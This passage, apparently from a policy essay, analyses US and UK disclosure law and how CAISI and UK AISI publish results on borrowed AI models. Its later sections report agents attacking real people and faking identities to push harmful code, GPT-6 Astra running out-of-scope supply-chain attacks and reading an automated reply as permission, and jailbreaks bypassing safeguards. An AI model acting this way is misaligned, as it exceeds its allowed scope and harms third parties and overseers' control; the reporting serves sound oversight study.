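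The exemption protects a tester's findings much less, because it covers only information "obtained from a person" outside the government. During the 2008 financial crisis, Bloomberg's reporters asked the Federal Reserve which banks had borrowed from its emergency programmes. The same appeals court ruled in 2010 that the exemption did not cover the loan records, because the Federal Reserve's own lending had generated them. But information from outside the government doesn't become the government's own just because an agency includes it in a document. In *Gulf & Western Industries v. United States* (1979), an appeals court in Washington let an agency withhold a contractor's data that appeared in a government audit report.

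A failure rate that CAISI measures looks more like a loan record than a contractor's data, because CAISI wrote the test, ran it and counted the failures. A company could reply that CAISI got the number only by using a secret product, so the number is information that the company supplied about that product. No court appears to have decided this question for a borrowed AI model. The company's argument is strongest when a result would let a competitor work out how the model is built, and weaker when the result shows only that a safeguard failed.

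### The Trade Secrets Act

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't forbid it to publish, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). The prohibition comes from the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law that applies to federal employees. An employee who discloses protected business information without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

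The Act covers information about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "apparatus", among other things. Unlike Exemption 4, it also covers what an employee learns "by reason of any examination or investigation", which could describe a model evaluation. Read literally, the Act might make it a crime to publish almost any unwelcome test result.

Courts have read the Trade Secrets Act less alarmingly. In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), the appeals court in Washington held that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency generally can't choose to release information that falls within the exemption. Where no exemption applies, however, FOIA requires disclosure, which provides the legal authority the Act demands. So if a failure rate from CAISI's tests falls outside Exemption 4 and no other exemption covers it, the Act shouldn't prevent its release. But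 a CAISI employee who got any step of this reasoning wrong would, at least in theory, risk prosecution, and could reasonably want approval from a lawyer or the company before publishing.

None of this held CAISI back with the Chinese models it downloaded, because it needed no confidential information from their developers.

### How officials use the exemptions

Anyone could file a FOIA request for CAISI's agreements. The Intercept (2026) sued for records of the Pentagon's AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Before an agency releases a company's confidential material, it generally has to notify the company and consider its objections. The company can then sue to block the release.

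A lawsuit over the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release suggests how broadly officials may interpret the exemptions. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the nonprofit requested the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. The government first produced 132 pages, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that officials had redacted nearly everything of substance. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

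Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), citing the government's list of what it withheld, reports that officials withheld all 60 pages they found and invoked Exemption 4 for 46 of them. Those 46 pages were emails and one letter telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. Officials had written the messages, but argued that the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Bot Mutiny, a little-known outlet, found no court ruling on the claim.

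If a court accepts that argument, CAISI could try a similar one for its test results, arguing that they derive from a confidential model. The cases differ because a partner's name in a government email may be the same name that appeared on the company's list, whereas a failure rate didn't exist until CAISI ran the test.

### The British memoranda

The British government has been more open about its agreements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, has published the full text of its memoranda with three developers. The memoranda contain little information about testing and deal mostly with economic growth, public services and scientific research.

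DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions UK AISI in a single passage, which says the two sides will continue their research on capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions a possible new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) makes the strongest commitment, promising UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. None of the three explicitly promises access before release.

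All three agreements are voluntary and not legally binding. Only the Google DeepMind memorandum has a fixed length, 36 months. None has a procedure for ending it early, although either party can stop cooperating because the agreements are not binding. None has a clause on the confidentiality of test results or on UK AISI's right to publish them. The Google DeepMind memorandum has a clause on shared data, but it concerns privacy law and personal data.

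Each memorandum is also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so it doesn't affect any contract the parties have signed or may sign. If UK AISI has made a developer an enforceable promise of secrecy, it is presumably in a separate contract. The memoranda don't reveal whether any such contract exists. The Australian Government (2026) took the same approach in its memorandum with Anthropic, a statement of intent that has no legal effect and allows for separate arrangements on specific subjects. Even a memorandum published in full may therefore not include the rules that testers work under.

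### What British information law protects

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to DSIT and therefore to UK AISI. Its closest counterpart to Exemption 4 is section 41, which exempts information a public body obtained from someone else if disclosing it would be a breach of confidence that the supplier could sue over. As in the United States, the wording fits a developer's documents better than a tester's measurements.

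It also applies poorly to contracts. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's deal with the airline Ryanair, the Information Tribunal held that a concluded contract is generally not information that one party obtained from the other. Someone requesting UK AISI's contracts with developers could rely on that decision, though DSIT might still withhold technical details in them.

DSIT has other grounds for refusing to release a tester's own results. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm anyone's commercial interests, whoever produced it. Section 22A covers unfinished research that somebody intends to publish, if early release would cause certain kinds of harm, and section 24 covers national security. Under all three, the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater. Section 23, which protects information that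 comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, has no such test. It could matter when UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

These sections govern what DSIT can refuse to hand over, and they don't stop UK AISI from publishing on its own initiative. Britain has no close equivalent of the American Trade Secrets Act, so the main legal limits are the terms of any contract, the rules on official secrets and the common-law duty of confidence. That duty usually arises when someone receives private information and the circumstances make clear that it should stay private. Borrowing an unreleased model could well create this duty, but a court can excuse a disclosure that serves the public interest, and revealing a serious danger to the public would be an obvious example.

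### A worked example

Suppose a developer lends CAISI an unreleased model and a confidential description of the filter that blocks dangerous answers. A tester splits a harmful request across several messages, and the model gives a dangerous answer in 60 of 100 attempts. The description helps explain why, because it shows that the filter checks only one message at a time.

The table sorts what the tester now knows, assuming that no CRADA applies, the work is unclassified and the unpublished agreement adds no restrictions.

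| What the tester knows | Source | Can CAISI publish before release? | Can CAISI publish after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's name and launch date | Developer | No | Yes, both are now public |
| The filter's design, from the description | Developer | No | No, unless the developer publishes it |
| The attack worked in 60 of 100 attempts | Tester | Unclear, and not with the model's name | Probably |
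| The messages used in the attack | Tester | Unclear | Probably, though it may be unsafe |
| Why the attack worked | Both | No, if it reveals the filter's design | No, if it reveals the filter's design |

A useful report has to name the model, but before release the name is still the developer's secret. CAISI could write that an unnamed American model failed 60 times in 100. That would reveal very little about the developer's business, but readers couldn't tell which product to worry about.

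At release the name becomes public, and so does the model's behaviour, because any customer, including CAISI, can try the same attack. If CAISI opens an ordinary account, repeats the 100 attempts and again gets 60 dangerous answers, it has the finding without relying on the loan. The company would then struggle to argue that the number is confidential information it supplied, although CAISI would have to comply with the customer terms of service.

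If the developer instead fixes the filter before launch, the version that failed never reaches the public, and CAISI can't repeat the result on the product people use. That gives the company a better argument that the failure concerns a confidential prototype. Readers might still learn something from how close the flaw came to release, and CAISI could still argue that the measurement is its own, but the legal position is less certain.

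The explanation is the hardest part to separate. CAISI can't copy the filter's design from the company's description. But if the tester had worked out the same weakness only by sending messages and studying the answers, the explanation would be CAISI's own work, and CAISI could probably publish it after release. A careful tester would therefore record which conclusions came from experiments and which from company documents, ideally running the experiments before reading the documents.

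Even if no confidentiality rule covers the attack messages, publishing a working attack on a model in public use would help anyone who wanted to misuse it. CAISI could reasonably publish the failure rate but withhold the messages until the developer had fixed the filter.

The table depends heavily on its assumptions. A CRADA, classification, or a binding promise in the unpublished agreement, such as one to let the developer approve every report, could prevent CAISI from publishing the failure rate. Without any of those restrictions, the known rules would probably let CAISI name the model after its launch and report that the safeguard failed 60 times in 100. If CAISI still published nothing, the reason would have to be caution about the law or a decision by CAISI or its superiors.

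## What have government testers published about American models?

In late 2024, the American centre and UK AISI published evaluations of two named American models that both institutes had tested before launch. This is roughly what the law would probably allow in the earlier example. CAISI doesn't appear to have published a full evaluation of an American model since. UK AISI has published several, including two that describe behaviour developers would not want publicised.

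### The record by date

The table lists the main government publications that give results for American models and shows how each publication scores on the four marks of candour. A failed safeguard or misconduct by a model counts as an adverse finding. A high score on hacking tasks counts only as a capability result, because it may please the developer even if it alarms the public.

| Date | Publication | American models covered | Named? | Figures? | Adverse findings? | Method? |
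|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | US and UK institutes, joint report | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on safeguards | Yes |
| Dec 2024 | US and UK institutes, joint report | o1 | Yes | Yes | No, capability only | Yes |
| Sept 2025 to July 2026 | CAISI, four reports on Chinese models | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and others | Yes | Yes, some pooled | In passing | Yes |
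| Apr 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | No, capability only | Yes |
| About end of Apr 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | No, capability only | Yes |
| May 2026 | UK AISI | Newer Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | No, capability only | Yes |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, on open-weight models | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and others | Yes | Yes | No, capability only | Yes |
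| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, on Kimi K3 | "Most cyber-capable U.S. models" | No | Yes, pooled | No | In part |
| Aug 2026 | UK AISI | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Yes, on conduct | Yes |
| Sept 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on conduct | Yes |
| Dec 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | No, capability only | Yes |

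The testers named the American models in every row except the joint report on Kimi K3. The rows differ more in what the testers reported about those models. In its own reports since 2025, CAISI has used American models as a point of comparison for Chinese ones and mentioned unfavorable findings about the American models only in passing.

UK AISI has published more than this. In November 2025, for instance, it published a post on its alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Alignment tests look for models that act against the intentions of the people in charge of them. UK AISI has also published results without naming the models, as in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology summarises that report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

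### The joint reports of 2024

The two institutes published their evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, 2024, and their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on December 18. They had tested both models before launch but published the results after the models were on sale.

In the Sonnet report, testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. The institutes softened this by noting that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems. The o1 report covered only what the model could do. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model the American institute had tried.

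These reports are old and the two models are long obsolete, but the reports are useful evidence about the agreements. The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that August evidently allowed the government to publish a report naming a borrowed model and stating that its safeguards had failed. The Trade Secrets Act has not changed since. However, the companies may have approved the text before publication, and the parties have since renegotiated the memoranda, perhaps with tighter terms.

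### What CAISI now prints about American models

A reader who wants CAISI's view of an American model today has to look in a report about a Chinese one. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report, for example, frankly compares two American competitors by name, showing that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 25 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges.

CAISI has been less specific about safeguards. Its first DeepSeek report gives a single jailbreaking figure for all the American models. The closest it has come to publishing an adverse finding about a named American model is a handful of cheating cases it traced to GPT-5 and o3. Developers, rather than CAISI, have made its more serious findings public. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) disclosed two security holes that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent.

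Even that channel seems to have narrowed. Transformer found that the documents accompanying GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, it may have reported its findings only inside government, or the companies may have left them out.

### More than 40 evaluations

NIST said in its May 2026 announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then, CAISI had published full reports on about seven models that it had set out to evaluate: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and five Chinese models. If each model counts as one evaluation, more than 30 evaluations had no public report.

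NIST gave no list of these evaluations and no breakdown by country, so the total doesn't establish that there are 30 or more unpublished reports on American models. The wording of the announcement suggests that NIST was counting tests done under agreements with developers, all of which are American companies or parts of one, but the total may include tests of the Chinese models that CAISI downloaded. NIST also didn't explain what it counts as one evaluation. If CAISI tests three successive versions of a model for both hacking and biology, that could be one evaluation or six.

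CAISI could hardly have named the models that were still unreleased in May. Some tests may have been too small or inconclusive to be worth reporting.

The figure shows little more than that CAISI does much more testing than it publishes. At least some of the unpublished work concerns American models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before a government decision took Mythos and Fable offline in 2026. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research altogether, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so it no longer publishes research on Chinese models either. It still issues documents about method. In November 2026 it asked for public comment on a draft about how to measure the help that AI gives people with a task, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

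### UK AISI on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and kept it from general release because it considered the model too powerful. UK AISI published its own results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The hardest part of the test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

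UK AISI published a similar report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks later. The model passed an average of 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists UK AISI's scores for other models: 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few runs, so UK AISI's results don't show which of the two models was the better hacker.

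In May, UK AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

These reports count against the simple form of the access explanation. UK AISI depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which it could not have got through an ordinary subscription, yet it published the model's name, the figures and the method.

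But the reports did little harm to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was unusually dangerous, and UK AISI's results supported that account. They also independently confirmed that the model was the best of its kind. UK AISI did point out that the simulated network had no active defenders, which makes the results less impressive. Even so, a tester that wanted to stay on good terms with the companies that lend it models could comfortably publish reports like these. A better test of candour is what UK AISI does when it catches a borrowed model misbehaving.

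### The August incident

On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a routine hacking test had been taking action against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It published an account on August 4, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

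The test was an ordinary one. To compare an existing simulated network with a new one, UK AISI ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which it can do because it is "a trusted testing partner", according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

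Staff who reviewed the records found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented identities to win over the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

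Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (about 3%). Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The incident shows that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it would, or of how the two companies' models compare.

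UK AISI took much of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agents to treat going out of bounds as the only way to succeed. Nobody was watching the tests live, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. OpenAI writes in its own account that the instructions listed which simulated networks the agents could attack and which systems were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. UK AISI adds that its mistakes are not the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

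It also warned that it couldn't tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Some evidence suggested that they thought the whole exercise was fictional, and some suggested otherwise.

This document is very candid by the four marks. UK AISI named two companies whose cooperation it needs, reported how the actions were divided between their models, and described its own errors in detail. Some of that candour was probably unavoidable. UK AISI had to tell GitHub, which hosted the software project, and the other people affected, and a member of the public had already examined the harmful code, so the story could easily have come out anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed similar incidents in July, which made another disclosure less embarrassing.

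But none of that obliged UK AISI to publish the count for each model. On October 23, long after the news was out, it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 in particular had done it.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

UK AISI published its results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 28. The whole test took place in a simulation, so there was no real incident to disclose, and UK AISI could have kept the test private without anybody noticing.

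UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test. It gave each model a security task with a limited scope and watched whether the model attacked software outside that scope. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with code that other people's software relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra still occasionally completed an attack after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

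Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. In some of those cases, it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The result has limits. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release and with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. UK AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. This could have raised the rate if Astra treated the environment as fake and attacked more freely, or lowered it if Astra treated the exercise as a test and acted more cautiously.

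Still, an intimidated tester would be expected to bury a finding that a company's newest model misbehaved more than four times as often as the one before it. UK AISI published that finding under the model's name, with a figure for each of the three models. The main reason to discount this as evidence against intimidation is that OpenAI had already included findings from the tests in its system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes. UK AISI was therefore elaborating on something OpenAI had agreed to make public. Publishing over the company's objection would have taken more nerve, and there is no known case of that.

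### OpenAI kept lending

OpenAI does not seem to have punished UK AISI for either report. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that OpenAI confirmed UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran with their safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was still giving UK AISI access to its newest model in the form that reveals the most about it.

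UK AISI built the Zero Energy network with stronger defences than its earlier networks and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

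Much of the report consists of caveats. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including that the network was small and had no human defenders. UK AISI also voluntarily disclosed a set-up error that let the models start further inside the network than it intended. The error undermines some of the headline result.

GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks by then. UK AISI had also waited to publish its reports, until Astra's release in one case and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in the other. This fits the legal position on unreleased models. It also means nobody can use UK AISI's reports to decide whether to release a model.

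### Kimi K3 beside the American models

In their joint report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI compared the Chinese model with American models they had obtained differently. When the report came out on July 23, 2026, Kimi K3 was on sale, but its weights were still unpublished. The testers ran the American models with system-level safeguards disabled, which almost certainly required help from the models' developers.

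The institutes used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. The Last Ones is the simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. The American average on ExploitBench comes from a chart in the report, for which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the numbers.

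| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into the most serious kind of attack, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the test The Last Ones once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this as a sign that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. One success in ten shows that this is possible, but it is statistically consistent with a true success rate of anything from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes add that four closed models had already finished the test, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

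The set-up was reasonably fair for comparing raw ability. The institutes disabled the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals probably made little difference to either side's results. The gap is also far too large for small differences in set-up to explain, even allowing for the hosting problems that limited which tests the institutes could run on Kimi K3.

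The same scores are a poor guide to which model is more dangerous in public use. Anyone who opened an account with Moonshot in July could use the model that scored 32%, but the American model scored 76% only after the institutes removed filters that come with the public version. How much hacking help the American company's customers could get depends on how well those filters work, and the institutes reported no test of them.

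### Only Kimi's safeguards get a finding

The institutes listed among their main findings that Kimi K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting cyberattacks. They did not test the American models' safeguards, and wrote only that these were off for the tests and are on in the public versions. A casual reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the American safeguards had passed a test that Kimi K3's had failed.

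They might not have passed. When the British government summarised UK AISI's first two years of testing in December 2025, it said that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, though the time needed to find a bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. American safeguards may well be much harder to get past than Kimi K3's, but the joint report contains no evidence on the question.

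A fair comparison would have needed another round of tests that put the same requests to every model and used the public versions of the American ones. CAISI knew how to do this, since it ran its GLM-5.2 safeguard tests on public American versions. The institutes may have lacked the time, because they published only a week after Kimi K3's release.

### Why the American models have no names

The institutes name Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 throughout their report but refer to the American models only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, described them as "top, unnamed US models" the day after the report was published. The institutes updated the report on August 12 but still did not name the American models.

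Pooling the results hides the differences between models as well as their names. An average of 28.5 steps could come from several models that all got about that far, or from one that always finished and another that often got stuck. The average therefore can't help a company decide which American model to worry about or which to buy for its security team.

It is also hard to tell which models are in the pool. The success rate of six in ten on The Last Ones matches the rate UK AISI had published in May for the newer Mythos Preview, but this may be a coincidence. The institutes say that the four models that had finished the test were publicly released, and Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release.

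The developers may have lent their models on condition that the institutes not name them beside such results. This explanation fits the access argument best, but no source confirms it, and the agreements that might contain such a condition are unpublished.

There is also decent evidence that the agreements don't generally forbid naming borrowed models, since both institutes had just named some. In the same month, CAISI's GLM-5.2 report named the American models it had tested with their filters off. UK AISI, writing alone days before the joint report, named American models on the same simulated network. It reported that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5.

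A narrower version could still be true. The pool may have included a newer model with stricter terms, and the institutes may have left out every name so that one missing name wouldn't stand out. Or the reason may have nothing to do with the developers. Two governments had to agree on a text within a week, and a single American average was the quickest way to make their point about Kimi K3. American officials may also have preferred to compare the United States with China without ranking American companies against each other, especially as the administration had reportedly told CAISI the month before to stop publishing its assessments.

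## How could dependence on access make a tester less candid?

A developer that gives a tester access to a model can influence what the tester publishes in three ways. The tester may be required to keep some information confidential. It may show the developer a draft and soften the text in response. Or it may be free to publish everything but hold back because it wants access to the next model. Any of these could lead to the same report with little detail, but each would produce a somewhat different pattern in what the tester publishes over several years.

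### Bans, edits and self-restraint

A ban on disclosure usually covers a type of information, such as a model's design or anything about an unreleased version, whether or not it embarrasses the company. Reports should therefore omit both good and bad news of that type, and only until the ban ends. UK AISI waits for a model's release or announcement before publishing, which fits such a ban but could also be a courtesy, and only the unpublished agreements could show which it is.

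Testers have a legitimate reason to show the developer a draft, since the developer knows its own system and can catch mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing "undue influence on conclusions". In practice, it is hard to separate correction from influence. The American and British institutes wrote in 2024 that jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added that other companies' systems had the same weakness. The testers may have wanted to include that as useful context, or it may have been a concession to Anthropic. If developers often softened reports, readers would see bad figures accompanied by excuses, but only a draft or an email could show who had asked for the excuses.

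A tester that held back to protect its access would leave a more selective record. It would publish capability scores, which companies can usually accept, and leave out safeguard failures. It would be more candid about the same company's products when it had tested them as an ordinary customer. It might also avoid running a test likely to go badly for the company, which would leave no hidden result to find. For their report on Kimi K3, the institutes did not test the American models' safeguards. That fits this pattern, but they were also working in a hurry.

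Outsiders can rarely tell which of the three applies. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They add that public information seldom shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

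### A rule for when to publish

Self-restraint needs no contract or draft, only a judgement about what the tester stands to lose. A simple model makes that judgement explicit. Suppose a tester has an embarrassing finding about a borrowed model, and four quantities matter:

- P is what publishing the finding is worth to the tester, including the benefit to the public and to its own reputation.
- A is what each later round of access is worth.
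- d is the discount, a fraction below 1 by which the tester values each round less than the one before it. The tester may care less about the distant future, or expect the arrangement to end for some other reason.
- q is the probability that the developer responds to publication by withdrawing access for good.

If access continues, the next round is worth dA today, the one after it d²A, and so on. The whole series adds up to dA/(1 − d). Publishing gains the tester P but puts that sum at risk with probability q, so the tester should publish if

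P > q × dA/(1 − d)

If, for illustration, A = 1, d = 0.9 and P = 2, then future access is worth 0.9/0.1, or 9. The tester publishes only if 2 is greater than 9q, so q must be below about 22%. Although publishing is worth twice as much as a round of access, a 25% chance of losing access is enough to make the tester keep the finding private.

The result depends heavily on the discount and on how long the developer stays angry. In the table, A stays at 1 and P at 2 while the other assumptions vary.

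| Discount (d) | Length of withdrawal | Value of access at risk | Publish if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Permanent | 9 | 22% |
| 0.95 | Permanent | 19 | 11% |
| 0.5 | Permanent | 1 | Any value |
| 0.9 | Next three rounds | 2.44 | 82% |
| 0.9 | Next round only | 0.9 | Any value |

An agency risks the most by being blunt if it plans to test models for decades, and risks little if it expects to lose its access soon anyway. A developer that withholds one model and then relents does little to deter testers from being candid.

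The tester could also publish a milder report, but the rule covers only publishing everything or nothing. Suppose the full report, still worth 2, carries a 30% risk that access is permanently withdrawn. The expected loss is 2.7, so silence is better. A version without the worst figures might be worth only 1.2 but carry a 5% risk, for an expected loss of 0.45 and a net gain of 0.75. Fear of losing access should therefore lead to cautious reports more often than to no reports. CAISI has published no full evaluation of an American model since 2024, which is more silence than we would expect from this reasoning, unless CAISI thought even a mild report was too risky.

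A tester may also stay silent for reasons other than fear. If it reports a flaw privately and the developer fixes it, the public gets much of the benefit without publication, and P may be small. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes with having "materially improved the security of our systems". A tester that sees its job as helping developers might publish very little even if q were zero.

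### What a developer can take back

The developer of an open-weight model can't take back the tester's copy. It could close its next model, but to punish one tester it would have to withhold the weights from everyone, and the tester could still buy access like anyone else. If a critical report raised the chance of closure by one percentage point, the expected loss on the illustrative numbers would be at most 0.09, which is less than the value of publishing even a minor fault. If the access explanation is right, reports on downloaded models should be long and contain many small criticisms, much like the ones CAISI wrote about DeepSeek.

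Testers can use a closed model as ordinary customers, which also limits what its developer can take away. The value A should therefore count only what a loan adds to an ordinary account, mainly early access and a version without filters. Losing these would matter little to a tester of public safeguards, but a great deal to one who measures hacking ability.

### Anthropic's pause in July 2026

Nobody has measured q. Anthropic did stop outside tests in the summer of 2026, for reasons that had nothing to do with criticism.

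Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day after finding cases where Claude may have reached the internet. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, says the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and has since resumed both. Reuters reports that the pause on outside evaluations lasted "several weeks".

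Anthropic had a clear safety reason for the pause, which it applied to its own staff too. The pause also began twelve days before UK AISI published its account of Mythos 5's misconduct. It apparently didn't reach every tester at once, since on July 28 UK AISI was still running a test that included Mythos 5.

The episode does show that a developer can stop outside testing within a day and then decide how it resumes. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. By default, testers must run the model in a sealed environment without internet access. They should have the model try to escape before each evaluation, and they should use a monitor that can end the run during the evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to work out whether they can reliably catch a model that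 goes out of bounds.

These demands are reasonable after what went wrong in UK AISI's July test, and none of the listed practices restricts what testers may publish. But a developer could also set conditions for bad reasons, and a tester under a voluntary agreement has little choice but to accept them.

### Did criticism cost UK AISI its access?

OpenAI continued to give UK AISI access to its newest models after the critical reports of August and September 2026. That is encouraging, but two reports are very little evidence. Even if each report had carried a 22% chance of withdrawal, UK AISI would have kept its access through both about 60% of the time. A risk that high would look unlikely only after about a dozen such reports without a withdrawal.

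The published reports are also a skewed sample, because a tester is more likely to publish when it thinks the developer will tolerate the result. The findings that would have angered a company may be the ones that outsiders have never seen. Testers hold back because they believe they could lose access, and a developer never has to withdraw access if that fear is enough. If no developer had ever done so, it could mean either that developers are tolerant or that testers are careful.

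Retaliation might also be hard to recognise. A developer could give testers access to its next model three days before launch instead of three weeks, and blame a busy schedule. Short access periods, like the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, are common enough that a punitive one wouldn't stand out.

### Governments can retaliate too

The rule depends on the developer having all the power, which is a strange assumption when the tester is part of a government. For example, the US government effectively took two new Anthropic models off the market three days after their release in June 2026.

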